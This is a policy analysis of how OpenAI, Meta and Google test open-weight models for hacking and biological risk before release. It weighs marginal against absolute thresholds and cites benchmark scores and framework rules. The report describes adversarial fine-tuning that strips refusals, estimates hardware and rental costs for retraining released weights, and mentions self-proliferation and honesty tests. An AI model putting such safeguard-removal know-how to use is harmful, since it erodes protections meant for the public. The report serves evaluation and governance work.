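Suppose the best score among released models starts at 50 and each new release raises it by 3 points. The fourth release brings it to 62, above a fixed threshold of 60. But if every developer accepts an increase of 3 points over the best existing model, all four models pass the marginal test, and each developer can truthfully say that it added little.

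Scores could rise this way even with a tolerance of zero, because real tests are imprecise. On a 52-question test like the one OpenAI used for laboratory troubleshooting, a true increase of 3 points would usually be too small to distinguish from chance. Each developer could honestly report no significant difference while scores across the field kept rising.

When Wallace and colleagues published the gpt-oss results, they urged developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any single large jump. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases can compound.

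An absolute limit would stop the fourth release in the example if its developer accepts the limit. If that developer publishes anyway, the others must decide whether to keep holding back models that now add nothing to what is already available. Even a fixed threshold can therefore depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other company.

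Tse and colleagues propose that developers periodically review whether the release threshold should change in light of the cumulative trend. They would also set lower thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line, their term for an unacceptable outcome. They don't say clearly what should follow from a review. Their thresholds also depend on how well society can absorb harm, so a review could justify a stricter limit if models have improved or a looser one if defences have improved.

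A developer could make the review more definite by fixing the date of the baseline. In the example, the fourth model is only 3 points better than the third but 12 points better than the best model at the start. A rule that no model may exceed the starting score of 50 by 10 points or more is equivalent to an absolute threshold of 60. OpenAI's High threshold for biology already has a dated baseline, since it measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021.

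Another part of Tse and colleagues' framework matches the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models, and recommends lighter measures for models well below them. Because this baseline rises as closed models improve, an open-weight model can become more dangerous and still qualify for the lighter measures. The framework would then depend on the red lines to identify the danger.

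### How the 2025 yardstick has aged

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it considered every model it had tested well below the High level in hacking. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the level above High. OpenAI judged that the model, if suitably equipped, could discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks with little human direction.

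Independent tests support the rating. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has stronger security controls than earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 successes for GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168, and 11 for GPT-6 Astra at $429.

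The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so success against an alert company would be harder. Still, gpt-oss and o3 had scored 0% without hints on much simpler ranges in 2025.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking but have improved quickly. CAISI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out in June 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook it in July, as The Decoder reports, and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 took the lead in August. Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. In July, UK AISI measured a lag of four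 to seven months for open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The comparison with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is more worrying than a lag in months might suggest. Anthropic restricted access to that model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits by itself. On ExploitBench, a test based on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Anthropic figures given in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). Chance could easily explain the difference. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.AI, but CAISI had separately found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

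GLM-5.3 was also a larger step than those in the invented series. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.AI's own ExploitBench scores as 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 54.4 for GLM-5.3. These scores appear to give credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 had completed none of the exploits when the British and American institutes gave it the same test. Different test conditions may account for some of the gap, but a marginal test against K3 would probably have flagged GLM-5.3. Z.AI held the weights back at first because the model had become better at finding flaws than the company had planned, then published them two weeks after announcing the model.

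Now that GLM-5.3 is available, the marginal test is much easier to pass. Another developer could release a model that builds complete exploits as often as GLM-5.3 does and correctly report that it adds no new hacking ability. In August 2025, the same model would have been far better at hacking than any model people could download.

If open models stay six to seven months behind, one will match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability around March or April 2027, though this is only a rough projection. UK AISI cautioned that the lag it measured could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026, but GLM-5.3 has since come close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The lag may also differ for other abilities. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, open-weight models have been only about four months behind since January 2026, and neither figure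 measures biological ability.

OpenAI's method of using a closed model as a ceiling has also become harder to apply. A score below o3's is still evidence that a model is below High capability, but the leading open-weight models of late 2026 are much better at hacking than o3 was. A score below Astra's would not show that a model is below High, because a model can be weaker than Astra and still reach that level.

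OpenAI released the weights of the gpt-oss-safeguard models after gpt-oss, but it relied on the 2025 estimate for them and did not repeat the attack. OpenAI's release list for late September to early November 2026 indicates that its more recent launches were hosted products such as GPT-6.1 Sol, and the company does not appear to have published a second study of malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High. They thought that continuing to release weights safely would then probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

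## Meta: from Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta began releasing the weights of its Llama language models in February 2023, two and a half years before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Fortune (2026) describes this openness as an early way for Meta to stand out from its competitors. In *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), which announced Llama 3.1, Meta also argued for open access by predicting that it would lead to safer AI.

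The public record suggests that Meta tested the Llama models mainly in the form it released. Wallace and colleagues criticised the Llama 3 report, among others, for relying on refusal rates. Dombrowski and colleagues, who conducted their search after the release of Llama 4, found no tests of Meta models with their safeguards removed. Meta may have run such tests without publishing the results.

### Code World Model: no retraining

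The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains why Meta left adversarial fine-tuning out of its tests. Code World Model (CWM) is a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model that writes and reasons about code. Meta dated the report May 11, 2026, but the tests appear to be older. They follow a risk framework that Meta had replaced by then, and the three comparison models all came out in 2025: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

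Meta tested all four models without removing their refusals or training them further, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It called fine-tuning a valuable direction, cited OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, and said it intended to try the approach on future open models.

The assumption leaves out users who download a copy that somebody else has fine-tuned. It also fits badly with Meta's own threat scenarios, one of which concerns high-skill actors who want high-impact biological weapons. A group that can recruit skilled biologists can presumably also recruit someone who knows how to train a model. Hardware isn't a great obstacle either. At two bytes each, 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes, so one server is enough for a low-memory method such as LoRA.

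Meta did try to bring out the models' abilities in other ways. It used the developers' recommended settings, allowed very long answers, tried a range of system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's request) and reported the best results.

To test hacking ability, Meta gave the models the multiple-choice exam WMDP-Cyber and three sets of practical exercises. In the exercises, a model could type commands and run Python programs. For each exercise, it had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes, and Meta counted the exercise as solved if any attempt succeeded.

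| Hacking test | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 63.6% | 69.0% | 70.5% | 61.4% |
| Cybench challenges solved, of 40 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Hack The Box machines broken into, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hack The Box steps completed, on average | 41.0% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 41.9% |
| Attacks on compiled programs, of 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Hack The Box is a website with practice machines for people learning to break into computers. Meta told the models what kinds of flaws each machine had and which steps to take. When a model failed a step, Meta gave it the correct result so it could try the next one. Even with this help, no model fully broke into any machine.

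The practical scores probably understate what all four models could do. In Meta's test, gpt-oss solved 27.5% of the Cybench challenges with ten attempts at each, whereas CAISI recorded 49.5% for the same model. Different test setups may explain the gap, and Meta acknowledged that its basic tools might have held the models back.

Refusals may also have lowered some scores. On Cybench, gpt-oss sometimes outlined a strategy for solving a challenge without carrying it out, which Meta called a "soft refusal". OpenAI had reported that gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking exercises, but a count of outright refusals might miss answers like these. If soft refusals lowered gpt-oss's score, CWM looked more dangerous by comparison than it was. If CWM also gave soft refusals, its score was too low. Meta wrote that a more comprehensive evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning to bring out the missing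 behaviour.

### A stronger case in biology than in hacking

Meta's chemical and biological tests included three from SecureBio and several public ones. Meta also developed two private tests with the Frontier Design Group and outside experts. For these, the experts worked out which laboratory tasks an attacker would need to do, then wrote questions about safer organisms with similar properties. One test, BioKnowledge Proxy, covers practical knowledge and failed experiments. The other, BioProtocol Proxy, has 400 questions based on 60 full laboratory procedures.

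| Test (scores in %) | Human experts | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 22.0 | 23.8 | 25.7 | 27.3 | 40.7 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0 | 31.2 | 33.2 | 39.4 | 48.1 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33.0 | 32.7 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| WMDP, biology | – | 78.1 | 83.2 | 86.4 | 86.3 |
| WMDP, chemistry | – | 64.6 | 65.9 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
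| BioLP-Bench (errors in procedures) | – | 17.7 | 12.5 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| BioKnowledge Proxy, one right answer | – | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 76.5 |
| BioKnowledge Proxy, several right answers | – | 28.7 | 35.2 | 40.7 | 42.2 |
| BioProtocol Proxy | – | 43.6 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 50.3 |

Meta also ran three tasks from LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, and found that CWM again performed no better than the other models. One of the tasks asks about findings in specific papers, and a tool for searching the papers raised scores on it dramatically.

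The models seldom refused the biology questions. gpt-oss had the highest refusal rate that Meta mentions, 3–4% on the two private tests, so removing refusals would have changed little. The main thing missing from the biology work was capability training.

Meta concluded that CWM performed at or below the level of the other open models and was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks. It rated the model "moderate", which allowed release under its framework. The results mostly support Meta's comparison, although CWM clearly beat Qwen3-Coder at finding errors in laboratory procedures. CWM's scores are less reassuring on their own, because they roughly matched those of the human experts on all three SecureBio tests.

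Meta tested all four models as released, which avoided the unequal treatment in OpenAI's comparison. But its conclusion holds for retrained models only if training would raise their scores by similar amounts. In virology, CWM trailed gpt-oss by 16.9 points, so to catch up it would have to gain at least 16.9 points more from training than gpt-oss did. On Cybench, it trailed by one challenge. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a retrained CWM would add little biological risk, but weak evidence about hacking, where a coding model seems most likely to improve.

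The assessment also included an honesty test of how often a model contradicted its own knowledge under pressure from a prompt. CWM scored 55.5% when the grader could see its reasoning, and gpt-oss scored 87.3%. Meta presented the test as early research, and it has little bearing on what an attacker could train the model to do.

### What the frameworks require

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Both sort models into moderate, high and critical risk. Under the old version, Meta would release a moderate-risk model, withhold a high-risk one and stop work on a critical-risk one. The new version lets Meta go ahead with a model at any risk level if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

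At the same time, Meta lowered the threshold for the high rating. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which few models could do while similar ones existed. Now it only has to "substantially contribute" to one.

Meta applies its standards to open and closed models alike, but the new framework calls for extra tests when the weights will be public. Before such a release, Meta "will" train the model in the relevant fields to try to find the upper limit of its capabilities, but it only "may" test a version that no longer refuses requests. This weaker commitment matters less because Meta typically makes its first risk assessment on a version without safety measures. When it tests the safeguards of an open-weight model, it also considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour by training it further.

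With this commitment, Meta brings its policy close to OpenAI's method and abandons the reasoning behind the CWM tests. However, the framework sets no minimum for the attacker's compute, data, skill or time, so a very small training run could satisfy it. Meta promises that its published reports will describe elicitation, including the time and resources spent, so readers could judge how serious the attempt was.

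The framework is more precise about hacking. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple challenges. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, it counts as high until Meta has tested it on more realistic attacks. For an open release, Meta also has to measure the model after fine-tuning. Suppose a model scores 70% in its best category before fine-tuning and 80% after. Meta could offer it as a hosted product without further hacking tests, but would have to run them before publishing the weights.

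For models above moderate biological risk, safeguards must withstand attacks. In Meta's example, a model must respond safely to at least 80% of dangerous biology requests, and to at least 40% when the user tries to bypass its refusals. Fine-tuning can push both figures towards zero, so refusals alone can't lower an open-weight model's risk from high to moderate, though Meta never states this explicitly in the framework.

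It also barely covers what other people do to a model after release. A clause on modifications presumes that minor fine-tuning or added tools leave the risk level unchanged, and requires safeguards at least as strong as before. Meta can follow that rule for its own updates but can't enforce it on copies other people have downloaded. The presumption is least reliable when someone trains the model to be dangerous.

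### Muse Spark: rated high and kept closed

In April 2026, Meta applied the new framework to Muse Spark, which it released only as the model behind its Meta AI assistant. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards, because Meta could not rule out that the model would materially help someone carry out an attack. It rates hacking risk as moderate or lower. The main capability scores come from Muse Spark without retraining. The framework requires capability training only when outsiders will be able to fine-tune a model.

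To reduce the biological risk, Meta trained the model to refuse, added systems to detect persistent misuse, and monitored users' behaviour over time. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said Muse Spark was unsuitable for open-sourcing. The refusal training was the only one of Meta's safeguards that would have remained in published weights.

Meta gave this rating even though a comparable open model may already have existed. It tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the bottlenecks an attacker would face. For biological threats, the best open model scored 56.3% and Muse Spark 50.0%. Both scored 92.0% on the practical execution of an attack. Muse Spark led on chemical threats, 66.7% to 53.3%. A developer that considered only marginal risk could have used the biological results to argue for release.

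Meta later offered outside developers an updated version through an interface on its own servers, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. This widened access but left Meta in control of the weights.

### Muse Glimmer: below the framework's threshold

In August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, meaning that it was trained to reproduce the larger model's behaviour. Compressed versions can run on a consumer graphics card. The model card, reproduced on Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page, describes no adversarial fine-tuning, no version with the refusals removed and no attacker budget.

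According to the card, the framework did not require any of this. Its rules cover "Frontier AI", which Meta defines by dangerous capability or by the amount of computing used in training. Meta decided Muse Glimmer fell outside the definition because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway as a precaution and rated it moderate or lower in every area.

Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's hacking rating from that of Muse Spark, a broadly stronger model that had received the same rating. But Meta had rated Muse Spark as a hosted product, with misuse monitoring as added protection. The framework requires Meta to test an open-weight model's hacking abilities after fine-tuning. Muse Spark's moderate rating was given without that test, so it doesn't show how a smaller model would perform after fine-tuning.

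Meta tested Muse Glimmer directly in chemistry and biology. The table below compares its scores with those Meta published for Muse Spark in April and for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. The comparison is approximate, because Meta may have changed its test set-up between April and August.

| Test (scores in %) | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 37.0 | 49.7 | 48.0 |
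| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 52.3 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 41.5 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5 | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2 | 85.6 | 84.2 |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 87.3 | 81.9 |

Muse Glimmer was well behind Muse Spark on virology and molecular biology but only 3.4 points behind on human pathogens. On all three SecureBio tests, it also scored above the human-expert figures in the CWM report. With scores this close to those of a model Meta had rated high, it would have been useful to know how much training could increase its capabilities.

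Meta argues in its card that the release was unlikely to enable new threats because models of similar size had similar abilities and larger open models had greater ones. The card's figures largely support this. Google's Gemma 4 beat Muse Glimmer on four of the six tests, and Kimi K3 beat it on all six, though Muse Glimmer led the two models of its own size on ProtocolQA. Meta also ran its tests of the bottlenecks attackers face and again reached a rating of moderate or lower.

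### Muse Spark Open: more refusal training

Meta also planned to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark itself, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September but would not say whether that version would be open, Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On October 15, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter version of the Muse Spark 1.2 model it had launched in August.

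The release announcement, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), does not mention adversarial fine-tuning. It gives no attacker budget or scores for a version that was retrained or had its refusals removed. Meta says it evaluated the model for the most severe risks and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. The announcement refers readers to a model card for detailed results.

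The main safety change Meta describes is additional training after the August release. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta engineers, the training was meant to make the model more resistant to misuse when it runs without the filters and other protections of a hosted service. This should help against people who use the model unmodified, but not against anyone who fine-tunes it to comply with harmful requests.

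Meta also made retraining easier. On the day of the release, its engineers added support for Muse Spark Open to TorchTitan, a free tool for training large models, including by reinforcement learning. That gives anyone who can rent the hardware part of the infrastructure that OpenAI assumed its hypothetical attacker would have.

The hardware is expensive but well within a seven-figure budget. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 1,632 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker would need at least 21 of them just to hold the weights. Suppose that 48 chips leave enough room for LoRA training. At the October rental price of $2.74 an hour, they would cost about $95,000 for 30 days:

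48 × 720 hours × $2.74 ≈ $95,000

Training all the weights would take far more memory, but running the finished model takes less. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers, so people could run a modified copy at home.

There is also some reason to think further training could make the model more capable. Muse Spark Open shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3, so the improvements in 1.3 presumably came from later stages of training. An outsider would lack Meta's data and methods but would start from the same base.

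Meta's announcement does not explain why the company considered the biological risk of Muse Spark Open acceptable. In April, Meta had rated the first Muse Spark high for biological risk before safeguards, and Muse Spark Open comes from a later version that is probably at least as capable. Meta may have found a lower risk when it tested the newer model, or decided that the extra refusal training was enough. It may also have changed the thresholds, since the announcement cites a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" instead of the April document. The announcement also leaves unclear whether Meta's promise of capability training before an open release still applies. If Meta relied on the refusals, adversarial fine-tuning was the most important test.

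By October, Meta could have argued more strongly than in April that opening a model like Muse Spark would add little risk. Kimi K3 was already available and had scored higher than the first Muse Spark on three of the six tests in the table and close to it on two others. That argument would not obviously be enough under the April framework, however. The framework covers disasters that people could not bring about without general-purpose AI, so a competitor's open model does not make the danger less relevant.

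*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder, a more advanced system, proprietary. People could download and retrain Muse Spark Open before they could read its full evaluation report, which Meta promised "soon".

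## Google: how Gemma models are tested before release

Google has published four main generations of its open-weight Gemma models since early 2024. Its technical reports describe several kinds of safety tests, but none in which Google first fine-tuned the model as an attacker might. Google may have run such tests without publishing them.

Many people use and alter these models. Farabet and Lacombe announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* (August 2026) that Gemma had passed a billion downloads. Google counted more than 100,000 variants that developers had published in two years, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *谷歌开源端侧模型家族 Gemma 总下载量破 10 亿次，派生超 10 万个变体* (2026).

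### The first three generations

Google's researchers acknowledged in *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024), the report on the first models, that they "cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent", even though the terms of use prohibited it. They added that nobody had yet established a framework for evaluating open models.

Mesnard and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions, which Google had trained to follow requests and avoid harmful answers. They used public benchmarks for toxicity, social bias and truthfulness, and internal red teaming, in which staff look for ways to make a model misbehave. Their report gives no results for hacking or knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They expected the release to have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger systems were already available.

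Google published far more for the second generation. In *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), the researchers again used instruction-tuned models. They tested CBRN knowledge with multiple-choice questions and called it "low", without giving scores. They also tested the 27-billion-parameter model on hacking, finding flaws in code, persuading people, and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to set up copies of itself on other machines and obtain the resources to run them.

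| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF hacking challenges solved, of 76 | 34 | 28 | 62 |
| Google's own hacking challenges solved, of 13 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Hack The Box challenges solved, of 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-proliferation tasks completed, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps completed within those tasks, of 45 | 22 | 16 | 25 |
| SecretPatch, questions on flaws in code | 72% | 74% | 67% |
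| People persuaded to run suspicious code | 11% | 14% | 17% |

The same report includes a hacking score for CodeGemma 1 7B, a first-generation coding model that solved 12 of the 76 InterCode challenges. The first Gemma report contained no hacking results, so a result missing from a report does not prove that Google skipped the test.

Google then published less about its testing. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) adopted the rule of thumb that thoroughly evaluating a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. Google ran a "streamlined" set of tests on the instruction-tuned models and reserved deeper ones for models that might pose a heightened risk. Human raters judged answers to many artificial hostile prompts, and Google reported a low rate of policy violations without giving the figure. It repeated the CBRN questions because Gemma 3 had improved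 at science and mathematics, and again called the models' knowledge low, but it reported no hacking test.

### "The same rigorous safety evaluations"

Google announced Gemma 4 on April 2, 2026 (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026). In June it added a 12-billion-parameter model, which *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented as suitable for laptops. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026), published in July, and Google DeepMind's model card both state that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Gemini, Google's family of hosted models.

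The published results cover prohibited content: child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. Google reports "minimal policy violations" and major improvements over earlier Gemma models, again without figures. It gives no results for CBRN knowledge, hacking or self-proliferation.

The comparison with Gemini could mean only that Google runs the same content tests on both model families. It could also mean that Gemma 4 went through the dangerous-capability assessments that Google runs on its most advanced Gemini models. If it did, Google has not published the results, although Google DeepMind promises full results for its frontier models in their safety reports. Even then, the comparison would not imply that Google tested adversarial fine-tuning, which does not appear in its framework for those assessments.

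| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested for safety | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned | Not stated |
| Harmful content | Benchmark scores | Benchmark scores, verbal result on policy violations | Verbal result | Verbal result |
| CBRN knowledge | Not reported | "Low", no scores | "Low", no scores | Not reported |
| Hacking | Not reported | Scores published | Not reported | Not reported |
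| Tests after adversarial fine-tuning | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### Hosted and downloaded models

Google tested Gemma 4 without safety filters, which was the right choice because people can run the model without them. But the same violation rate has different implications for an open-weight model and a hosted one.

Suppose a model breaks the content policy on 2% of hostile prompts, and a hosted service's filters catch 90% of those violations. The rate that reaches users of the service is

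0.02 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.002, or 0.2%

Training away a downloaded model's refusals might raise its rate of harmful answers from 2% to nearly 100%, which is why OpenAI, Thinking Machines and the Apertus team tested models with their refusals removed.

Google has not reported how well Gemma's refusals survive fine-tuning, and Hossain and colleagues' tampering experiments on small open-weight models give little reason for optimism.

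An attacker may not need to remove refusals from Gemma, because Google also publishes the pretrained versions, which have had no instruction tuning. These are harder to use as assistants, but an attacker could train one to follow instructions without ever training it to refuse. Google filters unsafe material out of the pretraining data, which offers some protection in both versions. It does not say whether the filters remove technical knowledge useful for weapons.

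Google has also loosened the licence. The first Gemma models came with a list of prohibited uses, but Gemma 4 uses the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which has none. The change probably has little effect on people planning serious crimes.

### What Google's framework requires

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, the company's equivalent of OpenAI's High threshold. A model reaches the CBRN level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A lower "tracked" level covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. The hacking level covers help with high-impact cyberattacks. These levels come from version 3.1 of the framework, dated April 17. Google announced Gemma 4 before that date, so version 3.0 was current at the time.

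Google commits to a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, defined as one whose general abilities approach or exceed those of other Google models. For less capable models, it "may" consider characteristics such as size, origin and general benchmark scores to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. Gemma 4 presumably belongs to this second group. Because the definition is relative, open models can keep improving without qualifying as frontier models, provided Gemini improves too.

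The framework states that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards, but it does not rule out publishing a model that has reached a critical level. Google can waive the recommended protection against theft of the weights if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. It must still find the remaining risk of misuse acceptable, and it can take into account that other public models are as capable and less well protected. The framework's suggested safeguards include safety training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification, but of these only safety training would remain in published weights.

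Google sets no specific rule for models that outsiders make by fine-tuning released weights. It promises further checks on new versions of a model only if Google itself deploys them. When it judges the remaining risk, it may consider later improvements in capability and the chance that someone will deactivate the safeguards.

For its capability tests, Google says it seeks to use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". Fine-tuning could count as one of these other augmentations, but Google does not commit to it, whereas Meta now promises capability training before an open release. Google does accept that outsiders may try much harder than its own evaluators to bring out a model's abilities, and that evaluations should therefore be conservative.

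Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, before version 3.1 of Google's framework came out. They criticised discretionary wording such as "may consider" and warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Google's current rules for open weights have both problems. A later commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new tracked levels but found that the framework still relied on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

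### Does a small model need less testing?

Google has a reasonable case for testing Gemma less than Gemini. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters. When Google published its report, people could already download two much larger models, Z.AI's GLM-5.1, with 744 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion. Both scored slightly higher than Gemma on Arena, where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. An attacker who can run the larger models may have little reason to choose Gemma, and fully assessing all five Gemma 4 sizes might be expensive and reveal little.

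But small models are also easier to misuse, because many more people can run and retrain the 31-billion-parameter model than one with 744 billion parameters. The smaller model takes up 64 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one H100, and Google's compressed version takes up about 19.

Light testing was also easier to justify for Gemma 3 than for Gemma 4, which is much more capable. The smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, roughly matches the largest Gemma 3 model on several tests.

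| Test (scores in %) | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 85.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.1 | 44.0 | 80.0 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (long tasks on a command line) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 36.0 |

Part of the gain comes from Gemma 4 reasoning in writing before it answers, which Gemma 3 did not do in these tests. Attackers get that ability along with the weights, so the comparison should include it. E2B has the equivalent of 2.3 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Gemma 3 27B's, so small size alone is no longer a good reason to skip testing a model.

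The science result is even more striking after a correction for guessing. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing should score 25%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the share it knows is

(score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

This gives about 23% for Gemma 3 27B and 79% for Gemma 4 31B. Google tested Gemma 3's CBRN knowledge because of its progress in science and mathematics. Gemma 3 had gained 8 points over Gemma 2 on GPQA, while Gemma 4 gained 42 points over Gemma 3. By Google's reasoning, Gemma 4 needed the CBRN test more, but Google has published no result for it.

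Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer offers some indirect evidence. The four tests on which Gemma 4 beat Muse Glimmer did not include ProtocolQA, so at least two of them must have been SecureBio tests, where Muse Glimmer had beaten the human-expert figures. These scores do not prove that Gemma 4 could guide a novice through making a weapon, but they make it unsafe to assume that its knowledge is still "low".

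The gap in the hacking evidence is longer, as Google last published hacking scores for Gemma 2. OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss failed at hacking largely because it handled the terminal and long tasks badly. Gemma 4's improvement on Terminal-Bench suggests that this weakness limits its hacking ability less than it limited Gemma 3's.

Google might answer that it has tested stronger Gemini models thoroughly. The Gemma 2 results partly support relying on those tests, since Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on most of the dangerous-capability tests, though Gemma 2 beat it on SecretPatch. But a Gemini result can show that a weaker Gemma model is below the threshold only if the Gemini model was below it too. If the Gemini model was above it, the Gemma model could be on either side.

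The inference also leaves out fine-tuning, which could take Gemma past a threshold that the unmodified Gemini model stayed below. The inference would be much stronger if Google also tested an adversarially fine-tuned version of the Gemini model. If that version stayed below the threshold after a serious fine-tuning attempt, a weaker Gemma model probably would too, and Google would not have to repeat the experiment for every Gemma size.

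## Outside review and official guidance

A developer that runs an adversarial fine-tuning evaluation usually designs the attack, scores the results and decides on the release itself. For gpt-oss, OpenAI also sought outside review of its method from METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. METR later published an account of its advice, OpenAI's response and their remaining disagreements.

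### What METR saw

OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a retrained o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI had tried out the method. According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers also had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. OpenAI then ran the gpt-oss experiments in light of the reviewers' recommendations.

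The early start let METR improve the experiment but meant that it gave its advice without seeing results for gpt-oss. It read the published paper afterwards to see which suggestions OpenAI had followed. Wallace and colleagues also presented the paper at ICLR 2026, but the conference reviewed it too late to influence the August 2025 release.

OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, that were about bringing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, and that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. Fourteen business days is long enough to repair a test or add a dataset, but probably too short to recruit novices for a laboratory study or retrain three rival models for a fairer comparison.

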